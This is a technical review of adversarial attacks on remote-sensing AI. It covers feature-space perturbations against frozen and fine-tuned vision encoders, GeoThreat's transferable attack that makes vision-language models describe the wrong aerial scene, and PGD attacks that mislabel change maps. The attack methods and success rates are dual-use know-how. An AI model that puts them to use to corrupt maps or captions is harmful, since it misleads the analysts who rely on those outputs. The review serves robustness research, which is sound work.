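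Transfer was usually strongest between related networks. On UCM, a pattern computed on VGG11 lowered the VGG19 classifier's score by 57 points but the MobileNet classifier's by only 21. The four main networks were also trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and the attacker used ImageNet to prepare the patterns. An encoder pretrained by masked reconstruction on six-band satellite data has much less in common with a ResNet than these networks have with each other, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a pattern from one would work on the other.

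### How one attack reaches many heads

Suppose two organisations use the same frozen encoder f, one to map land cover and the other to recognise airfields. Both systems turn an image x into the same features, z = f(x), and then apply their own heads. An attacker with a copy of f can look for a perturbation δ that moves the features far from z, to z′ = f(x + δ). Both heads then receive z′, although they were trained only on features of ordinary images.

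For a linear head, the score of class k is wₖ · z plus a constant, so the attack changes it by wₖ · (z′ − z). The ResNet50 neuron in the target-value trial had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a rise of ten standard deviations adds about 2 to its activation. If a head gave this feature a weight of 0.5 for "harbour" and −0.5 for "forest", harbour would gain 2 on forest, enough to relabel any image on which forest had led by less than 2. A head with different classes and weights would make a different mistake on the same image. If a head gave the feature almost no weight, its scores would hardly change, which may be one reason attacking 12 neurons worked better than attacking one.

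In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues measured this effect on larger encoders, including DINOv2, a general vision encoder trained on unlabelled photographs. Their attack subtracts the average feature vector and then minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features, which makes them point in different directions. They limited the distortion to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255.

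With the small version of DINOv2 frozen, this attack on its features reduced a classification head's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and a segmentation head's overlap with the true map from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack computed on the segmentation head itself lowered the overlap slightly further, to 9.2, but left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

The same classification head kept 94.5% accuracy under heavy blur and 95.8% under JPEG compression, so the corruption tests did not reveal this failure.

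### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the attacker's copy no longer matches the victim's. The attack follows a gradient that the chain rule builds up as a product of slopes, one for each block of layers. In a study of video encoders, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, express the mismatch between the two encoders' gradients through the difference:

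∏ (Fᵢ + Hᵢ) − ∏ Fᵢ

Fᵢ is the slope of block i in the public encoder, and Hᵢ is the change that fine-tuning makes to it. If the encoder is frozen, every Hᵢ is zero, and the only mismatch comes from the unknown head. If the user fine-tunes all the blocks, small changes compound. For example, if each slope were a single number and grew by 5%, the product over 12 blocks would grow by about 80%. In a real encoder, the slopes are matrices, so the gradient also changes direction, and a step that harms the public copy may do little to the victim model. Attacks should therefore transfer less well as fine-tuning moves the weights further from their published values.

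Pulfer and colleagues tested this prediction on three encoders. They compared a frozen encoder with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and trains small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. They computed the attack on the public encoder each time. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images.

| Public encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
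|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning defeated most of the attack. The MAE (masked autoencoder) row is the most relevant to Earth observation because Prithvi and SatMAE are also trained by masked reconstruction, as is Clay, according to *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026). However, the encoder in this test learned from photographs, and Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet, which has many labelled images. A user who fine-tunes on a few hundred flood scenes may change the weights much less, and so may gain less protection.

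An experiment with satellite images suggests a less reassuring conclusion about full fine-tuning. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, attacked models built from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines objects in photographs. One target was SAM-Road, which extracts road networks from satellite images of cities. The attacker used only SAM's public encoder, with changes limited to 10 brightness steps. The attack searches for a region of harmful images around the original rather than a single one, on the theory that a broad region is more likely to overlap with the target model's weaknesses. It also moves the image's features towards the average for 40 of SAM's training images.

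SAM-Road's recall, the share of the true road network that it finds, fell from 67.9% to 20.0%. A simpler attack on the encoder reduced recall to 34.1%, and an attack on the complete SAM model, including its head, reduced it only to 47.1%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the last attack fits the original model too closely to transfer well. Of these results, the SAM-Road result is the closest to a direct test of a geospatial foundation model because it combines a large shared encoder with satellite images.

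Qin and colleagues say that the models they attacked include original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned encoders, and SAM-Road appears to be the fully fine-tuned one. If so, full fine-tuning protected it far less than it did the classifiers in the previous table. The two results don't contradict each other, because this attack was designed for transfer and had a larger budget, and tracing roads is a different task from labelling photographs. Still, a user can't treat full fine-tuning as a defence without testing it.

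In the video study, Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on a public video encoder and used them against detectors that find actions in video. At a budget of 8/255, their strongest attack reduced the average precision of three detectors with frozen encoders from about 50 to below 1. AdaTAD, whose encoder was fine-tuned, fell from 53.2 to 3.1. A basic iterated attack was, as expected, clearly less effective against AdaTAD, leaving it at 21 and the frozen detectors at about 7 or 8. Lu and colleagues also note that AdaTAD's developers used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. AdaTAD probably kept much of the public encoder, which would explain its vulnerability and fit the poor protection that LoRA gave in the tests on photographs.

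### Attacks on embeddings and on attention

A feature attack can target an encoder's embedding, which is its final feature vector, or its attention, the earlier step that sets how much each image patch contributes to the representation of every other patch. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked each separately in general vision encoders. One loss pushed the embedding away from its clean value. The other reduced the overlap between the attention patterns of the clean and altered images, so that the most influential patches lost influence.

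| Task and measure | Clean | Embedding attack | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (attack success rate) | – | 97.9% | 86.4% |
| Finding the caption for an image (attack success rate, top ten results) | – | 97.4% | 74.8% |
| Captioning (CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions) | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Segmentation (overlap with true map) | 0.450 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| Depth estimation (error, higher is worse) | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 |

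The embedding attack did more damage to classification and retrieval, which depend on a summary of the whole image, while the attention attack did more to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are. Silva and colleagues used a budget of 2/255 for the first two tasks and 8/255 for the other three, so the rows are not comparable with one another. The difference between the attacks within a row can also matter little in practice, since either one makes the segmentation map useless.

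Testing with only the embedding attack may somewhat overrate the robustness of flood and crop mapping models, which perform segmentation, while testing with only the attention attack may overrate the robustness of scene classifiers. Silva and colleagues also combined the two losses, and the combined attack was about as strong as the better single attack on most tasks. It would be a sensible default for testing an encoder used with many kinds of head.

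### Encoders that share a field but not their weights

All these attacks work best when the target model contains the encoder they were computed on. They often transferred poorly between separately trained general encoders. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on one version of CLIP and tried them on three other image-text models. The combined attack kept the top result from being a correct caption for 99.1% of images on the original model, but for only 2.4% to 6.4% on the others. Pulfer and colleagues compared 18 encoders and also found that transfer was inconsistent, though it was more likely between different sizes of the same model.

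Specialist encoders may be more alike. Pathology offers a parallel, because its foundation models also learn from large archives of one kind of image and are used with many small heads. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed a single fixed pattern on one encoder, UNI2-h, using only 900 tissue images. The search took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. They added the pattern to new images and tested seven frozen encoders, each with a linear head that sorted tissue into nine classes.

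Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12.3%. Among the six encoders not used in the search, Virchow2 fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise with the same maximum size barely reduced accuracy, so the pattern's structure caused the drops. That maximum was 20 brightness steps, much larger than in most of the tests on photographs, which may partly explain the stronger transfer.

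Wang and colleagues suggest that independently trained pathology encoders represent tissue in similar ways. They also made the search for the pattern less dependent on UNI2-h by randomly hiding parts of the image and ignoring the attention step when computing gradients. Without these measures, the pattern harmed UNI2-h more and the other encoders less. A tester who reports only results on the attacked encoder would therefore choose the wrong pattern for judging the risk to other encoders.

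Geospatial encoders might share weaknesses too, since many learn from the same public satellite archives. But the seven pathology models all take colour images and divide them into patches of the same size, whereas geospatial models differ in their bands, resolution and number of dates. A pattern for Prithvi's six bands has the wrong shape for a three-band model. The pathology pattern was also much weaker on tissue from an unfamiliar dataset, where accuracy fell by only about 20%. Tests in Earth observation should likewise include an unfamiliar region or season.

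### Direct attacks on geospatial encoders

A limited search found no gradient attacks on Prithvi, SatMAE, Clay, or the multi-sensor models DOFA and TerraMind. Such work may exist, but it is not prominent. This is consistent with the earlier audit, which found FGSM and PGD tests only for HyperSIGMA. Other recent work on large models for overhead imagery, such as *GeoThreat*, attacks vision-language models.

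Indirect evidence suggests that a frozen geospatial encoder would probably fail a white-box feature attack, because every frozen general encoder in these studies failed one at a modest perturbation budget. The attack's effect on a fine-tuned flood or crop model is much harder to predict because it depends on how much of the encoder the user retrained, how much data they used, and whether the attacker designed the perturbation to transfer.

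*The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* notes that Clay takes the time and location of an image as well as its pixels. An attacker who changes only the pixels leaves the time and location intact, which might limit the damage, though the head might largely ignore them. The survey also describes models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, which supply precomputed features for users to download. These users have no image input for an attacker to alter, but altering the images before the provider computes the features could affect every user who studies that place.

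One experiment could settle most of this with few resources by the standards of the field. A tester could compute a feature attack on Prithvi's public encoder and try the same altered images on a flood head and a crop head, testing each with the encoder frozen, adapted with LoRA, and fully fine-tuned. Each run would need a random-noise control with the same limit on changes to each band. The tester should alter the images before the pipeline resamples them and cuts them into tiles, because Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not withstand resizing or flipping. An attack that works only when applied to 224 x 224 crops would be a much smaller threat to a mapping service that prepares its own crops from full satellite scenes.

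## GeoThreat: making vision-language models misdescribe aerial scenes

GeoThreat, published in July 2026, is a targeted attack on vision-language models that describe aerial and satellite images. The attacker slightly alters an image so that the model describes a different scene of the attacker's choice. In one example, several models described a residential area as a parking lot with cars.

GeoThreat moves an image's features towards a point the attacker chooses, whereas most of the feature attacks in the previous section moved them away from their clean values without the attacker choosing the resulting error. The attacker needs the image file and a picture of the target scene, but doesn't need the victim model's weights and never queries it. The attacker computes the change to the image on five public surrogate encoders and relies on it transferring to the victim model.

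### Matching the whole scene and its parts

All five surrogates are versions of CLIP, the encoder in GeoChat. Each produces one vector that summarises the whole image and one vector for every patch. GeoThreat minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over the surrogates:

loss = [1 − cos(g, gₜ)] + λ · mean over selected patches i of [1 − cos(pᵢ, rᵢ)]

Here g is the summary vector of the altered image and gₜ is that of the target. The first part shrinks as these two vectors align. The second part shrinks as pᵢ, the vector of patch i in the altered image, aligns with rᵢ, a reference built from the target. The weight λ balances the two parts.

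The attack uses half of the image's patches, favouring those that contribute strongly to the encoder's summary and can move it towards the target. The reference for each patch is a weighted mixture of target patches. Most of the weight goes to target patches that closely match the image patch and for which the image patch is also a close match. In the residential example, the attack might pull a patch of roof mainly towards patches of parked cars.

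GeoThreat argues that aerial scenes need both parts because a model uses local cues and overall layout together to interpret them. A beach and a port both show water beside land, and details such as the shoreline help tell them apart. In a beach image altered to resemble a port, heat maps from three models shifted from the shoreline to the water surface.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't show that it is specific to aerial images. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, had already combined whole-image and patch features to attack general vision-language models. The GeoThreat experiments covered only aerial scenes, so they cannot establish whether the second part is any less necessary for ordinary photographs.

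### Success rates by victim

The captioning test used 500 pairs of images from two collections of labelled aerial scenes, UCM (also used in the neuron-manipulation study) and SIRI-WHU. The two images in a pair always showed different types of land cover, and each served once as the source and once as the target. The images measured 224 x 224 pixels, the perturbation budget was 16/255, and every attack ran for 300 iterations.

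The attack was tested on seven models. Three were open general-purpose models (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL), two were built for overhead images (GeoChat and TEOChat, which compares images of one place over time), and two were commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash). The captioning tables have no results for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The table shows how often each attack produced a description of the target scene. The first figure in each cell is for altered UCM images and the second for altered SIRI-WHU images. All the attacks used the same five surrogates.

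| Victim | GeoThreat | SSA-CWA | FOA-Attack | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% / 88.0% | 64.4% / 72.6% | 57.4% / 69.4% | 42.0% / 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.2% / 80.8% | 47.2% / 54.8% | 23.8% / 44.4% | 18.6% / 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.6% / 83.0% | 64.8% / 70.2% | 48.6% / 59.6% | 36.0% / 51.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% / 70.6% | 29.6% / 39.4% | 15.2% / 24.8% | 8.8% / 18.2% |
| GeoChat | 72.0% / 75.0% | 45.2% / 55.2% | 37.4% / 48.4% | 30.2% / 39.8% |
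| TEOChat | 70.8% / 72.6% | 59.8% / 60.4% | 53.4% / 61.4% | 38.2% / 54.6% |

Jia and colleagues developed FOA-Attack. With 500 images, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and most of GeoThreat's leads are far larger. The choice of scenes also affects the results, as GPT-5-mini's changed by more than 20 points when the two collections swapped roles.

On the three open general-purpose models, GeoThreat led the strongest competing attack, an older method called SSA-CWA, by an average of 19.6 points. The developers emphasise its larger leads on the same models over two recent attacks, 46.6 points over VEAttack and 53.4 over V-Attack.

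In the classification test, each model assigned an image a scene category from a list, and the attack succeeded only if that category was the target class. The developers used ten fixed pairs of classes from the AID aerial scenes, with 50 images per class. They published the results as a chart, in which GeoThreat has the highest success rate on every model shown.

They concluded that the two overhead-image models, GeoChat and TEOChat, were especially vulnerable. But in the captioning tests, GeoThreat succeeded less often against these two, on an average of 72.6% of images, compared with 81.9% for the three open general-purpose models. Specialised training didn't protect GeoChat and TEOChat, but the evidence that it made them more vulnerable is mixed.

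The evaluation did not test any defence, such as compression, filtering or an encoder trained on adversarial examples. It also did not include RemoteShield, the model trained to answer consistently in fog, among the models attacked.

### Where the advantage comes from

The developers removed or simplified parts of the attack and tested each version on altered UCM images. The table adds AttackVLM, an earlier method that also matches image features.

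| Version | LLaVA-1.5 | TEOChat | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, five surrogates | 18.6% | 38.2% | 8.8% |
| GeoThreat, whole image only | 61.8% | 66.6% | 42.2% |
| GeoThreat, patches only | 53.8% | 65.2% | 36.6% |
| Both parts, random patches | 66.6% | 67.2% | 45.4% |
| Both parts, patches chosen by attention | 67.2% | 68.4% | 45.6% |
| Both parts, patches chosen by effect on similarity | 67.8% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
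| Full GeoThreat | 73.2% | 70.8% | 50.0% |

Combining the two parts beat the better part alone by 11.4 points on LLaVA-1.5, 7.8 on GPT-5-mini and 4.2 on TEOChat. The careful choice of patches helped most on LLaVA-1.5. On GPT-5-mini, the full method scored only 0.4 points higher than choosing patches by their effect on similarity, a difference of two images out of 500.

The gain between the first two rows is much larger. GeoThreat beat AttackVLM by 28 to 43 points even when it matched only the whole image, so most of its lead over that method comes from something other than patch matching. One candidate is the random shuffling of image blocks during the search, which discourages a perturbation from depending on one exact layout. The developers credit shuffling for SSA-CWA's strong results, and GeoThreat uses it too. None of the published ablations removes shuffling, so a tester can't tell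 how much of GeoThreat's success comes from its new loss and how much from this older technique.

The developers also varied λ and the share of patches selected. Success fell when the patches were weighted too heavily, or when too few or too many were selected. They ran these trials on altered SIRI-WHU images, one of the two settings in the main results. If they used the same pairs for both, the main results slightly overstate the attack's success.

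### Why an attacker uses several surrogates

A perturbation computed on one encoder can exploit weaknesses that no other encoder shares. Averaging the loss over several encoders favours perturbations that work on all of them, which are more likely to work on an unknown model.

GeoThreat measured this by running AttackVLM with each surrogate alone and then with all five. On altered UCM images, the best single surrogate, CLIP's ViT-H/14, averaged 16.2% across the six victims, and the five together averaged 29.0%. On altered SIRI-WHU images, the figures were 23.1% and 44.2%. GPT-5-mini was a partial exception, since on altered UCM images the smaller ViT-B/16 alone reached 11.8% with this victim, more than the 8.8% for all five.

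*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that compare prices, found a similar gain when it used complete vision-language models as surrogates. Attacks built with a single surrogate misled GPT-4o in 13% or 16% of cases, depending on the surrogate, and attacks built with both misled it in 41%. Adding two more surrogates raised this only to 45%. The figures are rounded and the study presents them as descriptive, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the second surrogate.

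The type of surrogate may matter as much as the number. FOA-Attack used three CLIP encoders by default, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026). The method introduced in that paper, PRAF-Attack, added DINOv2 and a small version of the vision-language model InternVL. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) also used several kinds of surrogate model. GeoThreat's five surrogates are all CLIP models. An attacker with a more varied set might do better against GPT-5-mini, but nobody appears to have tried this with aerial images.

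Using more surrogates increases the computation per iteration, which matters to an attacker who wants to alter a whole archive. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for ordinary photographs by training a generator to propose a starting perturbation. With it, PRAF-Attack reached 63.4% success in 50 steps, compared with 61.6% in 300 steps from a random start. The generator alone reached 54.9% with about a hundredth of the computation of a standard attack, so the computation required for 300 iterations per image is not much of a safeguard.

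### How far the victims were from the surrogates

The developers call the attack black-box because they didn't use the victims' weights. But many vision-language models contain a CLIP encoder, so an attacker with five CLIP surrogates may already have something close to the victim's encoder. The table lists each victim's encoder and GeoThreat's captioning success against that victim, averaged over the two directions.

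| Victim | Image encoder | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Probably EVA-CLIP-g, trained on CLIP features | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Own design, trained from scratch | 80.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | 77.0% |
| GeoChat | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version stretched to 504 | 73.5% |
| TEOChat | CLIP ViT-L/14, 224-pixel input | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Not public | 60.3% |

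Three victims use CLIP directly: LLaVA-1.5 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026), GeoChat (Kuckreja and colleagues) and TEOChat (*TEOChat*, 2024). InstructBLIP's encoder is a close relative of CLIP. The summary of *InstructBLIP* (2023) describes the model as built on the earlier BLIP-2 but doesn't name the encoder. However, *BLIVA* (2023) reuses InstructBLIP's link between image and language with the ViT-g/14 encoder from EVA-CLIP, and *BRAVE* (2024) lists EVA-CLIP-g as trained on CLIP's features.

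So four of the six captioning victims are poor tests of transfer to an unrelated model, although the surrogates were probably not exact copies of those victims' encoders. When AttackVLM used only CLIP's ViT-L/14, it succeeded on 8.6% and 13.8% of images against TEOChat, which nominally has the same encoder, compared with 23.0% and 36.2% when it used ViT-H/14. An exact copy should have done much better than a different network. Two CLIP encoders of the same design can have different weights because they were trained on different images, and the victims also process images at different resolutions.

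Qwen2.5-VL provides better evidence. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its developers redesigned the encoder and trained it from scratch, yet GeoThreat succeeded more often against it than against the three models with CLIP encoders. One stage of the encoder's training used CLIP's method of matching images with text, which may have helped the attack by producing similar features. Image size may also have helped. The model resizes each side of an image to a multiple of 28 pixels, so the 224-pixel images needed no resizing and the perturbation probably reached the encoder intact. LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat had to enlarge the images first, but the attack still worked on them in over 70% of cases, so it survives at least some resizing, unlike the attack by Pulfer and colleagues.

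The Qwen result is somewhat surprising given work on ordinary images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested untargeted attacks on versions of LLaVA with different encoders. The attacks transferred well among CLIP-based encoders, but transfer between encoder groups was limited, even when the models shared a language model. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) likewise found that targeted attacks transferred much better between models with similar encoders. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attack success fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, both of which the study classifies as true non-CLIP encoders.

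GPT-5-mini is the only captioning victim whose encoder outsiders cannot inspect, and it was the least affected. The attack still made it describe the wrong scene in half the cases in one test and 70.6% in the other, so the claim of black-box transfer holds for this model. But the evidence is limited compared with *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which tested 15 victims on 1,000 pairs, using attacks that start from ordinary images.

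### Whether an analyst would see the change

The budget of 16/255 is 6.3% of the full range of pixel values. GeoThreat calls the perturbations imperceptible, but it measures only the models' answers and reports no image-quality score or test with human viewers.

A rough limit follows from the budget. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of image quality, compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical size of the change:

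PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change)

If every value moved by the full 16 steps, the ratio would be about 24 decibels. A real perturbation moves some values less, so GeoThreat's images should score higher. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report more than 30 decibels for their own attack, which means a typical change of at most about 8 steps. Their attack uses the full budget only in the regions that most influence the description.

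PSNR does not measure where in the image the change falls. A grainy pattern of 16 steps would be easier to spot on calm water or bare concrete than on forest or dense housing, so visibility probably varies a great deal between aerial scenes. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, note that existing attacks often leave visible, easily detected artefacts. An analyst who zooms in might well notice the pattern, but could mistake it for compression or sensor noise. If a model captioned thousands of images automatically and people read only the captions, nobody would notice the change.

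### Judging a free-text answer

A caption has no single correct wording, so GeoThreat used a language model as a judge. The attacked model described the altered image and the target image in one sentence each. The judge rated how similar the two descriptions were, and any score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

Before the attack, none of the pairs passed this test, and the average score was between 0.08 and 0.17. The judge therefore rarely scores two different aerial scenes as a match merely because both captions begin with "an aerial view". But this control doesn't cover vague answers. If an altered image made a model describe buildings and roads only in general terms, the judge might give that description more than 0.5 for many urban targets.

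The comparison also uses the victim model's own description of the target image rather than the ground truth. If GeoChat misdescribes the clean target image, an attack succeeds by reproducing the same error. This is a reasonable measure of control over the features, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker gets the caption they want. The classification test is stricter in this respect because the target label is fixed in advance.

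A similarity threshold of 0.5 is a lenient test of success when an attacker needs a specific false report. Against GeoChat, GeoThreat succeeded on 72.0% of UCM images, and the average similarity over all the images was 0.63. If the failed attempts scored no lower than unaltered images, the successful ones averaged at most about 0.82, so many of them might fall below a threshold of 0.8.

Studies with ordinary images show that a stricter rule can sharply lower the success rate. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, an earlier method, M-Attack, averaged a success rate of about 10% on closed models at a threshold of 0.8 and 2% at 0.9. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. At 0.8, its new attack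 averaged 19%, compared with 11% for both M-Attack and FOA-Attack. It led at every threshold, which suggests that rankings can stay the same when a change of rule alters the success rates. GeoThreat's lead over its competitors is therefore more trustworthy than its absolute figures.

Judges can also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that their errors can inflate attack success rates. Those judges decided whether text was harmful rather than comparing captions, but human labels are a useful check on both tasks. People should label a sample of the caption pairs, particularly those that score near the threshold.

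### Models that have since been replaced

Both commercial models in the GeoThreat tests date from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released successors. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested Gemini-3.5-Flash, and Shahgir and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. GeoThreat's figures do not cover these newer models, whose encoders, training and image processing may differ from those of the versions it attacked.

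Later studies give no reason to assume that the weakness has gone. On general images, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report attack success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 93% without querying the target model beforehand. Finding out how current commercial models respond to GeoThreat would require a new test with aerial images.

The results for GeoChat, TEOChat and the other open models will remain valid for longer. Anyone who downloaded the tested weights and still uses them has the same model that GeoThreat successfully attacked, even if newer versions exist.

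## Attacks on maps of change between two dates

Semantic change detection compares two aligned images of the same place, taken at different times, and maps where the land cover changed, what it was before and what it became. An attacker can therefore alter either image or both. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, published in August 2026, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi tested six such models, all task-specific networks. They excluded geospatial foundation models from their experiments. They cite earlier work by Hao, Dang and Li, who used physical patches in the later image to fool models that detect only changes to buildings.

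### From two images to a change map

A semantic change model usually produces a land-cover map for each date and a change mask, which marks every pixel as changed or unchanged. The final result keeps the two land-cover labels where the mask shows change and discards them elsewhere. A changed pixel might be labeled "farmland" for the first date and "building" for the second.

The separate mask matters because comparing two independent land-cover maps turns many labelling errors into false change. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Semantic Change Detection with Asymmetric Siamese Networks*, using SECOND, their dataset of aerial images of Chinese cities. When they compared two separate maps, the areas marked unchanged overlapped with the truly unchanged areas by only 34.9%. HRSCD4, which has a separate change mask, reached 86.6%.

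Unchanged land fills most of a typical scene, so a model can have high overall accuracy without finding any change. Researchers prefer scores that give more weight to changed areas. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either covers, and averages the results for changed and unchanged land. The binary change F-score combines precision, the share of predicted change that is real, with recall, the share of real change that the model finds. Neither score measures whether the land-cover labels are correct. The semantic change F-score counts a changed pixel as correct only if its label is also correct, and the label for each date is scored separately.

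Yang and colleagues introduced another score, the separated kappa coefficient (SeK), which leaves out the pixels that the model correctly marked as unchanged:

SeK = e^(IoU − 1) · (ρ − η) / (1 − η)

Here IoU is the overlap between predicted and real change, ρ is the share of the remaining labels that are correct, and η is the share expected to be correct by chance.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pixels in a scene changed from farmland to buildings. Four faulty maps of this scene would score as follows.

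| Fault in the map | Overall accuracy | mIoU | Binary change F | Semantic change F | SeK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 50 changed pixels | 95% | 72.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 20.2% |
| Adds 100 falsely changed pixels | 90% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 20.2% |
| Right pixels, wrong labels at both dates | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reports no change | 90% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The missed-change map omits half of a new housing estate and the false-change map shows the estate at twice its real size, yet both have the same F-scores and SeK here. The map with the wrong labels has a perfect mIoU, but its overall accuracy is no better than that of a blank map.

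SeK values from different papers may not be comparable. *Changen2* (2024) warns that many papers calculate SeK over seven land-cover classes instead of over the types of change between classes. For HRSCD4 on SECOND, Yang and colleagues reported a SeK of 13.7, Yu and colleagues reported 12.1, and Shen, Yan and colleagues reported 20.1 in *Foundation Model-Driven Semantic Change Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026). Differences in training probably explain part of the spread. Yu and colleagues measured clean and attacked performance on the same trained models, so differences between papers do not affect their comparison.

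### Six models under a small budget

Yu and colleagues chose two convolutional networks (HRSCD4 and EGMSNet), two models with transformer encoders (BGSNet and CPGNet), and two state-space models (ChangeMamba and FoBa), which scan an image as long sequences. They trained and tested all six models on four datasets: HiUCD-Mini (cities, 0.1-metre pixels), SECOND (cities, 0.5- to 3-metre pixels), JL1 (cropland, 0.75-metre pixels) and LandsatSCD (dryland, 30-metre pixels).

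In the main test, a white-box attacker altered both images with PGD, taking ten steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 2/255 for each image. The attack maximised the error in the final land-cover labels at both dates. The table shows scores averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Clean mIoU | Clean SeK | Binary change F, clean → attacked | Semantic change F, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
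| HRSCD4 | 72.9 | 22.4 | 71.4 → 53.0 | 61.5 → 10.8 |
| EGMSNet | 80.3 | 40.5 | 80.1 → 60.9 | 74.3 → 8.4 |
| BGSNet | 76.6 | 33.8 | 76.6 → 52.3 | 70.6 → 8.0 |
| CPGNet | 80.5 | 40.8 | 80.1 → 57.5 | 75.2 → 8.2 |
| ChangeMamba | 81.4 | 42.7 | 81.0 → 57.8 | 76.0 → 8.3 |
| FoBa | 79.6 | 39.1 | 78.4 → 58.3 | 73.5 → 11.3 |

The attacked models still found much of the change but mislabeled it. In an extreme case, FoBa's binary F-score on HiUCD-Mini fell only from 61.2 to 60.3, while its semantic F-score fell from 52.0 to 4.3. An analyst who checked only whether the marked areas looked plausible could easily miss the attack. Yu and colleagues reported mIoU and SeK only for clean images. Measuring mIoU on attacked images would have understated the damage, since mIoU ignores the labels.

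Higher clean scores did not mean greater robustness. ChangeMamba had the highest clean scores, but under attack it fell below HRSCD4, which had the lowest clean scores. The dataset made more difference. Under attack, HRSCD4 kept a semantic F-score of 35.7 on LandsatSCD but only 0.6 on JL1.

The errors also took different forms. On JL1, HRSCD4 marked 67% of the unchanged pixels as changed, which would make most users suspicious. On HiUCD-Mini, EGMSNet marked only 10% of the unchanged pixels as changed and missed 2.5% of the real changes it had found before the attack, so its map would look much more credible. But 99.7% of the real changes it still detected had a wrong label for at least one date. This figure overstates the attack's effect because it includes pixels that EGMSNet had already mislabelled, and there is no error rate from before the attack to subtract.

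### Altering one image or both

An attacker may have access to only one of the images, for example if the older one is already in the user's archive when the attacker intercepts the new one. Yu and colleagues repeated the PGD attack with access to each image alone. The table shows the share of the clean semantic change F-score that each model lost, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Earlier image altered | Later image altered | Both altered |
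|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 61.1% | 58.2% | 85.4% |
| EGMSNet | 59.7% | 53.0% | 89.6% |
| BGSNet | 68.5% | 68.0% | 89.2% |
| CPGNet | 68.5% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| ChangeMamba | 61.2% | 58.1% | 89.7% |
| FoBa | 72.9% | 70.0% | 85.2% |

The attack also lowered the score for the other date's labels by 25% to 59%, although the attacker had not altered that date's image. One likely cause is the change mask, which the model computes from both images. If the altered image makes a changed area look unchanged, the final map loses the labels for both dates there. The score for the unaltered date fell least with EGMSNet and most with FoBa, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to how they combine the two images.

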